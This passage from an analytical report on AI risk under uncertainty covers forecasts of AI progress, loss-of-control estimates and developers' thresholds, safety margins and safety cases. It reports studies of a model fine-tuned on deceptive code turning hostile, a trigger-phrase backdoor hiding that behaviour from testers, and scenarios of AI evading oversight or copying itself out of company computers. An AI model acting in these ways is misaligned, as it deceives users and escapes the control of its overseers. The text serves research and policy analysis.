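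So the elicited numbers are best treated as scenario uncertainty with useful detail. Entirely new kinds of attack involve deeper uncertainty. The method estimates change as a multiple of a starting figure, which is zero for an attack that has never happened, so no multiplier can produce an estimate. Murray and colleagues call such attacks unknown unknowns and say that they need another method. Because the team knows that new attacks may come but cannot describe them, the category belongs under recognized ignorance, though any particular attack that nobody has thought of still falls under total ignorance.

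### How fast AI will improve

Both of these hazards depend on how capable AI becomes. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting events, and members of the public underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32 percent on a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September.

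If these forecasts were well calibrated and their errors independent, about half would have been too high. Nearly all were too low, but they all covered the same 18 months, and one unexpectedly fast period can make a hundred forecasters wrong together. Their errors should therefore count as something closer to one observation than to a hundred. The record does show that agreement among forecasters was poor evidence of accuracy. Someone who now raises every forecast to make up for past errors is assuming that forecasts for the next 18 months would otherwise be too low as well.

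METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that it was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would have reached 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because METR had moved to a new and harder set of tasks, but that is unlikely to explain a nearly fourfold gap.

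The pace of progress is hard to forecast because the trend may not stay steady. AI now helps to build AI, which could shorten the doubling time, while shortages of computers or data could lengthen it. The table gives horizons in hours of skilled work, starting from 27 hours and a first doubling that takes 3.6 months. In its three cases, each later doubling takes a tenth longer than the one before, the same time, or a tenth less.

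| Time ahead | Each doubling a tenth slower | Steady | Each doubling a tenth faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 220 | 270 | 390 |
| 2 years | 1,100 | 2,700 | 37,000 |
| 3 years | 4,200 | 28,000 | No finite answer |

In the last column the doubling times add up to only 3.6 / 0.1 = 36 months, however many there are, so the formula gives an infinite horizon after three years. That is impossible, so something would have to break the pattern first, but the formula can't be used to predict what or when. After one year the three paths are close enough that measurement errors could hide which one the world is on, but after two years they lead to very different outcomes.

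The uncertainty about the pace of progress is therefore close to statistical over a few months and close to scenario uncertainty over a few years. Some of it lies in the model's structure, since nobody knows whether the speed-up will cause further speed-up. The pace is an external force for most governments but partly a policy for the companies, which choose how much to spend.

The level of uncertainty also depends on who can see the evidence. In a separate assessment in November 2026, METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying its release could help other developers speed up. Outsiders are therefore more uncertain than METR, and a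 better forecasting method would not close that gap.

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the methods for forecasting artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and the gaps in those methods. It covers both forecasts and scenarios, which suits a question that moves to a higher level of uncertainty the further ahead one looks.

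### Losing control of AI

The most disputed hazard is that powerful AI systems might act against people in ways that nobody can stop. Estimates of its probability vary widely. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5 percent. Depending on how the question was worded, 38 to 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

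Todd's scores give some reason to discount the superforecasters, since they had also underestimated progress. But someone who misjudges how quickly AI improves can still be right about how well society copes with it. Nobody can test these estimates the way Cooke tests experts, because there are no past cases of human extinction to score them against. Part of the spread also comes from people answering different questions.

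The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne tried to make such estimates more orderly in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They start from the ways in which humanity might survive:

- **Technical plateau**: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau**: humanity bans research that would make it extremely powerful.
- **Alignment**: powerful AI does not destroy humanity, because its goals prevent it.
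- **Oversight**: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Destruction here means extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. AI with political control over people would not count if it left them a good deal of freedom in their own lives. The time frame is a few thousand years, far longer than the tournament's.

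The probability of destruction is then the chance that the first layer fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. With an even chance at each layer it is 0.5⁴ = 6.25 percent. The answer is very sensitive to the guesses:

| Chance that each layer fails | Probability of destruction |
|---|---|
| 30 percent | 0.8 percent |
| 50 percent | 6.25 percent |
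| 70 percent | 24 percent |
| 90 percent | 66 percent |

Two people whose estimates for each layer differ by 20 percentage points can thus reach total risk estimates that differ several-fold. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that each layer faces its own obstacle. For example, companies and countries compete to build AI, so a ban would need nearly everyone to agree. They conclude that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant danger. The arithmetic supports a modest version of this claim. Each layer must hold about 97 percent of the time to get the risk below one in a million, but only 69 percent of the time to get it below 1 percent, and plenty of reasonable people might believe the lower figure.

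Their other argument is that doubters can dismiss stories of how AI might destroy humanity one at a time, because they sound speculative, but must also believe at least one story of how humanity survives, and those are speculative too. This is a fair point about the debate, though it does not supply any of the numbers.

Grossi, who replied to them in 2025, accepts the formula and disputes what goes into it. If AI becomes extremely powerful, he argues, people will probably use AI to oversee AI. That works only if the overseeing AI is itself aligned, so this kind of oversight is useless in just the case where alignment has failed. He assumes that half of oversight's even chance depends on alignment. Once alignment has failed, the chance that oversight works drops to 25 percent, and the probability of destruction becomes

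0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375 percent.

He calls this an increase of roughly 33 percent, but 9.375 is 50 percent more than 6.25. He adds that a ban on research would also be a crude form of oversight. If a third of oversight's chance of success depends on a ban and another third on alignment, only a third of that chance remains after both have failed, and the result is 10.4 percent.

Grossi's figures are not quite consistent. If alignment has a 50 percent chance and always brings this kind of oversight with it, such oversight also has a 50 percent chance, but he gives it only 25 percent. Someone could also apply the 50 percent chance directly to the oversight that doesn't rely on alignment and get 6.25 percent again. Even so, layers that share a weakness protect less than their separate strengths suggest, and it is hard to imagine how well oversight would work if alignment had already failed.

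The probability of destruction also falls if there are ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest adding a layer for other survival stories, a catch-all hypothesis. If this layer has an even chance of failing, it halves the probability from 6.25 to 3.125 percent. If it contains four separate stories, each with an even chance of failing, the probability is 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.39 percent, and each further such story halves it again. Grossi concludes that people can state the probability only if they assume the list of survival stories is complete.

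He also points out that the layers can affect each other through people's choices. For example, an AI accident could lead to an attempted ban, and research funding could disappear. If powerful AI arrives anyway, overseers may have only outdated methods. A four-layer formula with fixed numbers cannot represent this, because the attempt to strengthen one layer has weakened another. The model's structure is therefore uncertain, as well as its inputs.

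Some researchers think loss of control should not be estimated numerically at all. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) review 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and criticize what they call speculative calculations of tipping points. They argue that the possible futures are too uncertain to forecast and too many to reduce to a manageable set of scenarios, so people can judge them only by how plausible their assumptions are. In the terms of the uncertainty matrix, that places loss of control under recognized ignorance. They would rather study how companies and institutions use AI now, since any future has to develop from those conditions.

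In favor of this position, precise-looking figures such as 9.375 percent suggest knowledge that nobody has, and the calculations leave out much of what governments and companies might do. The review is a weaker guide to the best case for the other side. It covers papers in two databases as of September 2024 and excludes blogs and books, where, according to the review, much of this debate takes place.

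People who defend rough numbers can reply that a decision may need only a threshold. Suppose a precaution costs €1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that a government values at €1,000 billion. It is worth the money if the probability of the disaster is above

1 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.2 percent.

The estimates of 0.39, 3.125, 6.25 and 9.375 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent are all above that threshold, so the government could act without deciding who is right. But using five unknown survival stories instead of four would bring the 0.39 percent estimate just below the threshold, and assigning a large enough value to the disaster would justify almost any precaution. Bareis and colleagues warn against reasoning from the worst possible outcome in this way, because it can draw attention and money away from harms that are already happening.

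Both sides have a case, and they are partly answering different questions. A rough number helps show whether a decision depends on the disagreement, but it is a poor description of what anyone knows. Loss of control has several named paths, so part of it is scenario uncertainty. Its mechanisms and range of outcomes are so poorly understood that most of it belongs under recognized ignorance, though research on present systems may reduce it.

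### A failure that surprised the experts

Researchers sometimes find evidence about present systems by accident. In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They took a language model that OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never did.

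The team repeated the training, changing only the examples so that the user asked for flawed code for a security class. The model learned to write the same code but did not become hostile, so the hostility apparently came from the deception implied by the original examples. In another version, the model misbehaved only when a question contained a particular trigger phrase, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

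Before publishing, the team gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones among them, and asked how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising. This evidence is rare and valuable because people usually claim afterwards that they saw a result coming. It cannot quite show total ignorance, though, because a survey makes people aware of every possibility it asks about. A researcher who reads "the model becomes hostile to humans" in a list can only report that it seems unlikely.

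Still, this failure reasonably belongs under total ignorance for most of the field before 2025, at least in the specific form of flawed code producing general hostility. The experiment turned it into recognized ignorance, since people could measure the effect but not explain it. In June 2025 researchers at OpenAI traced much of it to patterns inside the model that resemble a "toxic persona", and reversed it with a few hundred harmless training examples. That moved the known effect towards scenario uncertainty, though nobody can tell how many similar effects are still undiscovered. The path resembles that of the ozone hole, except that it took months and the first people to see the effect had produced it in a laboratory.

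### The placings together

None of these works uses the uncertainty matrix, so the entries for location and nature are judgements, except that Murray and colleagues describe their experts' doubts as epistemic. The last column shows whether each level is stated in a source or is a judgement based on the evidence.

| Hazard | Location | Nature | Level | Basis for the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes on city streets | Results | Mostly variability | Statistical uncertainty | Source: Waymo gives rates with confidence intervals |
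| Driverless cars in freeway work zones | Model structure | Mostly epistemic | Scenario uncertainty | Judgement |
| AI in familiar cyberattacks | Inputs and parameters | Epistemic; criminals' choices | Scenario uncertainty | Judgement; Murray and colleagues give probabilities but advise against relying on them |
| Entirely new cyberattacks | Model structure | Epistemic | Recognized ignorance | Judgement; Murray and colleagues say "unknown unknown" |
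| Pace of AI progress, next few months | Inputs | Both | Close to statistical uncertainty | Judgement |
| Pace of AI progress, next few years | Inputs and model structure | Both | Scenario uncertainty | Judgement |
| Loss of control | Context and model structure | Epistemic; people's choices | Mostly recognized ignorance | Source: Bareis and colleagues reject both forecasts and scenarios; Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give rough probabilities |
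| Emergent misalignment before 2025 | Model structure | Epistemic | Total ignorance for most researchers | Judgement, with the survey as partial evidence |
| Emergent misalignment since mid-2025 | Model structure | Epistemic | Between recognized ignorance and scenario uncertainty | Judgement |

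## How AI developers and regulators decide without reliable odds

Companies release new AI models every few months, so they and their regulators have to act on these hazards long before anyone has reliable odds.

In older industries, regulators often set limits as probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. These limits assume statistical uncertainty, because someone has to show that the true probability is within the limit.

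Developers of the most advanced AI mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must add protections. One example is the ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The company can use a threshold under scenario uncertainty because it does not have to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model or how often they would succeed. But ability is only a stand-in for risk. The danger also depends on how many criminals have access to the model and how well their targets are defended, and a threshold leaves out both.

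### Protecting against a danger nobody had confirmed

In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stronger protections than it had used for any earlier model, although it had not established that Opus 4 needed them. Anthropic worried that the model might help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The new protections included programs that check questions and answers in real time and block dangerous ones, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it without safeguards.

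Anthropic explained that its policy requires the stronger protections if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. The second case applied to Opus 4. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic* that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out". An unclear test result therefore leads to protections under Anthropic's rule, but would not under a rule that waits for proof of danger.

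Anthropic faced scenario uncertainty with Opus 4. It could describe the harm but gave no odds for it, and its rule did not require any. But nobody can rule out every danger, so a company that acted on every doubt would never release anything. The rule was workable for Opus 4 because the danger was specific, testing had put the model near the threshold, and the response had fairly modest drawbacks and was easy to reverse. Anthropic expected the blocking programs to stop some harmless questions and need moderately more computing, and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model did not need them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing the protections before it had a model that might require them. This preparation also made it easier to act on a doubt. If the only possible response had been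 to cancel the model, the same doubt would have been a much weaker reason to act.

Anthropic also announced that it had ruled out the need for the next level of protections, called ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critic's post from the same month, points out that in 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4 before reaching the level it was now using, and that its latest policy still did not publicly define it. A spokesperson replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy. Companies may revise their policies, but outsiders need a precise definition to check a claim that the need for more protections has been ruled out, which is much stronger than saying it cannot be ruled out.

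### A threshold met by expectation

Another threshold in Anthropic's safety policy applies if the company either observes AI speeding up AI research or expects it to. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

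Anthropic could test Opus 4, the model it was unsure about, but in November it was judging models that did not exist yet. Expecting something means thinking it more likely than the alternatives, which takes more knowledge than listing the possibilities but less than giving odds. On Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau's 2010 scale, this is medium uncertainty.

Acting on an expectation gives a company more time. Protections take months to build, and most recent forecasts had been too low, so a company that waited to see the speed-up would probably have acted late. But outsiders cannot test an expectation. Company leaders had also been slightly too optimistic in Todd's scores, so their expectations may trigger a threshold early. Triggering it early is safer than triggering it late if it leads to more protection, but less so if investors read the announcement as good news about the product.

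METR's work gives some reason to want a second opinion. Its assessment of the company's internal data, published a few days earlier, had found a speed-up, and METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The observed data might therefore have come closer to showing that the threshold was met than the company's wording suggests, though the two organisations may not have been measuring the same thing.

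### Risk tiers and safety margins in Europe

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a safety chapter for the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each serious risk, signatories define measurable tiers based at least on what a model can do, including one tier that the model has not reached. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin.

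As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, the margin has to allow for three kinds of trouble. The model may become more capable after the assessment, the testers may have failed to bring out everything it can do, and users may find ways round the safeguards. Suppose a company scores its models from 0 to 100 on a test of hacking ability and treats 50 as dangerous. Chance moves the score by about 5 points from one run of the test to the next, so a model whose true score is 50 will score below 42 only about 5 percent of the time. The testers also think that a determined user could get 10 more points out of the model than they did, and that better tools may add another 5 within a year. The company should then treat any model that scores above

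50 − 8 − 10 − 5 = 27

as possibly dangerous.

The 8 points come from repeated tests, so they describe statistical uncertainty. The 10 and the 5 are guesses, and the company might reasonably double them. Adding all three makes the margin look more exact than it is, but leaving out the guesses would be worse, because it would treat them as zero. The margin does not protect against a danger that the test does not measure.

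Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out safety margins. They also note that the code lets companies express a risk as a score, a table of likelihood and severity, or a probability distribution, in words or in numbers. One company may write "moderate" and another "2 to 5 percent". This freedom is useful because some hazards have a record and others have none, and companies do not have to invent odds. But a regulator cannot tell whether "moderate" means more or less than 5 percent, so the vagueness that Cooke calls shallow uncertainty remains.

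Some companies don't estimate a new model's absolute risk, only how much risk it adds to a baseline, often a rival's model already on sale. A comparison is easier to defend than a probability, but the baseline shifts as new models come out. If each release may add 5 percent to the risk of the one before it, 20 releases can multiply the risk by 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.7, even though each one passes. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to the frog in slowly heating water. Using a baseline from the same past date for every model could fix the problem.

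### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to add a given safeguard when a model reaches a given capability. It has the same form as the signposts and triggers of adaptive planning. But while an airport's planners watch passenger numbers, which they do not control, an AI company watches its own product, usually runs the tests itself, and loses money if the trigger is reached. Both approaches work only if people can measure the signal in time and will carry out the response.

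Sarma and colleagues want triggers tied to things that people can observe. They suggest that planners stop assuming slow progress if AI completes software projects of several weeks without help, or if it automates more than half of AI research. Both are hard to measure. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, time horizons would grow from 27 hours to 80, or two working weeks, in about five and a half months. But these horizons are based on success in only half of attempts, and it is unclear whether that would meet the trigger. On research automation, Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, but the estimate relied on ratings from the company's own models.

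METR also warned that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. A test stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it, and its replacement needs longer tasks. Skilled people need more time to write these tasks and to attempt them so that their results can be compared with the models'. Ziosi and colleagues add that testers often give a model fewer attempts, less computing power or weaker tools than real users will, so its score may understate what it can do.

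Faster progress also makes existing triggers too late. Suppose a company needs a year to build new protections and wants them ready by the time AI can do a 40-hour task. If the length of task AI can do (its horizon) doubles every seven months, the pace of early 2025, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 in a year, so work has to start when the horizon reaches 40/3.3 ≈ 12 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year, and work has to start at 4 hours. A company that kept the 12-hour trigger would then have only about six months to build the protections.

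In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally, which raised the practical question of whether companies will carry out their planned responses. The company argued that if it stopped while less careful developers went on, those developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had hoped, because models had come close to some of them and tests had not shown clearly whether the models had crossed them. The organisers of a November 2026 statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cite the change, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

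The company's first reason has some force, since a pause by one developer does little if the others use the time to catch up. But this was just as true when Anthropic made the commitment, so anyone relying on a similar promise should ask how competition might affect it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had noted that Anthropic's policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without such safeguards.

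Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, where players stopped contributing when they did not know how much money was needed to prevent a disaster. Suppose ten players have €50 each, and all of them lose everything unless their contributions reach a certain total. If they know that the total is €100 and nine of them have paid €10 each, the tenth keeps €40 by paying and nothing by refusing. Now suppose the total could be anything from zero to €200, with equal probability. If he pays, he has a 50 percent chance of keeping €40, worth €20 on average. If he refuses, he has a 45 percent chance of keeping €50, worth €22.50. Refusing is now better for him, but it leaves each of the other nine €2 worse off on average. AI companies face thresholds for danger that are at least as uncertain, although their situation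 differs from a laboratory game.

Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their if-then plans in advance, including the money set aside for them. Those who failed to act on their own triggers could lose a deposit. This would penalize broken promises, though somebody would still have to establish that the trigger had gone off. False alarms also do harm, because people lose faith in the triggers and press for looser ones. Mengesha also lists situations for which current policies have no trigger, such as a model that copies itself out of the company's computers but then fails to improve itself. Companies can set triggers for these situations now that somebody has described them.

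### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Several industries use them, and a few AI developers have begun to write them for particular risks. Instead of checking a list of rules, the company states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. A case for an AI model might run as follows:

1. The chance that this model will cause a catastrophe during a year of public use is below 2 percent.
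2. The model could cause a catastrophe in these ten ways.
3. For each of the ten, tests and safeguards keep the chance below 0.1 percent.
4. There is no other way that matters.

By the third step, the chance of a catastrophe from any of the ten named hazards is at most 10 × 0.1 percent = 1 percent, however the hazards depend on each other. If u is the chance of a catastrophe from something not on the list, the total chance is at most 1 percent + u. More testing of the ten hazards can lower the 1 percent towards zero, but it does not change u. The fourth step is a claim that the company's ignorance does not matter, and no result from the first ten tests can establish it.

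Open-ended testing helps a little, because testers who try to make a model fail in any way they can may find a hazard nobody had listed. If they find nothing, they have shown only that they did not find one in the time they had. They would probably have missed the trigger phrase in Betley and Evans's experiments. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. They add that engineers designed safety cases for mature technologies, and that safety cases are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model.

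One answer from defenders is that a company making a safety case does not claim to have found every hazard, only that the total risk is acceptable for a certain use and period. That is true of the first step above, but the company still needs u to be below 1 percent to reach its conclusion, and it has no more basis for this number than Savage had for calling the catch-all's probability "very small".

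Developers can also argue that a model is safe without listing every way it could cause harm. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, who described several kinds of safety case for AI in 2024, include arguments from inability, which claim that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe by any route. A program that only sorts photographs is safe in this sense, even though nobody has listed everything it might do wrong. This is the best argument for weak models, but it gets weaker as models improve, and it can't be used for a model like Opus 4, whose makers could not rule out a dangerous ability. Clymer and colleagues also describe arguments from control, in which the company assumes that the model may be trying to cause harm and argues that its safeguards would stop it. These arguments cover many motives the company did not foresee, but only for actions that pass through the safeguards.

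A third answer is that developers assume their list of hazards is complete whether or not they write that down. A company that releases a model after ten tests, without a safety case, also assumes there are no hazards beyond those it tested for. With a written case, a reviewer can find the fourth step and challenge it, and the company can reopen the case when something new happens after release. I think this is the most persuasive defence of safety cases, but it shows only that they expose the assumption, not that the assumption holds. It would help if the fourth step stated who had looked for other hazards, for how long and by what means.

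### Robust decision making applied to AI

Robust decision making, which tests policies against many possible futures, seems well suited to AI, where reliable odds are rare. It has produced results in one area of AI, driverless cars. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND studied when governments should allow these cars on the road. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* compares allowing them when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect. The comparison covers 500 scenarios that vary how the cars are introduced, how quickly people adopt them and how fast they improve. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, the earlier start could save hundreds of thousands of American lives over 30 years.

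A 10 percent safety advantage alone could not save so many lives. The same article reports about 35,200 road deaths a year. If cars that were 10 percent safer did half of all driving, they would prevent about 1,760 deaths a year, or about 53,000 in 30 years. Most of the gain must therefore come from the cars improving sooner because they are already on the road. This is plausible, but it makes the result depend on how fast the cars improve with driving, which a regulator can check as the miles accumulate.

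Driverless cars are the easy case, because everybody agrees on what to count and there were already good records of human driving. For the most advanced general-purpose AI, researchers have so far mostly recommended the method rather than applied it. Mengesha proposes it but runs no model. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that governments use it to choose which emergency capabilities to build, favouring those that are useful in many futures and those that protect cheaply against the worst. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, asks public bodies to plan for AI progress that slows, continues or accelerates, with controls that switch on automatically, but says nobody has tested the scheme. Xavier also reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published scenarios of AI progress to 2030 without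 probabilities because the evidence could not rule out any of them.

Other work has the same aim but skips the calculation. RAND has run 52 sessions of crisis exercises based on nine scenarios, in which officials and company leaders decide what to do about, for example, AI systems that act on their own. Rich Girven describes them as practice for decisions, not as predictions. They can show that a group of officials does not know whom to call, but 52 sessions are far too few to map the conditions under which a policy fails. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* selects its proposals by five criteria, the first of which is to target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm. The coastal town computed regret over a set of futures, but nobody did this for the 23 recommendations, so calling them low-regret is a judgement.

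In April 2026 Ziosi and colleagues judged that robust decision making and similar techniques were "largely untested" for advanced AI and that their suitability depended heavily on context. Nobody appears to have published a full study since. The main obstacle is the lack of a model comparable to the Colorado River study's working simulation of the river and its reservoirs. No such set of equations connects an AI system's abilities to what happens in the world.

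A narrower decision needs much less information. Suppose a company has a new model like Opus 4 and three possible policies. It can switch on strong protections immediately for €20 million. It can prepare them for €8 million and pay the other €12 million if a test finds a dangerous ability. Or it can wait until a test finds one, then pay €20 million for protections, with the delay causing €30 million of harm. If the tests miss the ability, the second and third policies each lead to €200 million of harm because the protections are never switched on. The figures are invented, and the table gives the regrets in millions of euros.

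| Future | Protect now | Prepare | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Dangerous, and the test finds it | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Dangerous, and the test misses it | 0 | 188 | 180 |

Preparing is better than protecting only in the first row, by €12 million, and worse only in the last, by €188 million. If the middle row is ruled out and q is the chance of the last row, protecting at once is better on average when 188q is more than 12(1 − q), or when q is above 6 percent. Any chance of the middle row would lower that threshold. The company can therefore choose without knowing the odds that its model is dangerous, as long as it knows whether there is more than about a 6 percent chance that the model is dangerous and its tests have missed it. It could pay outside testers to look for what its own staff overlooked.
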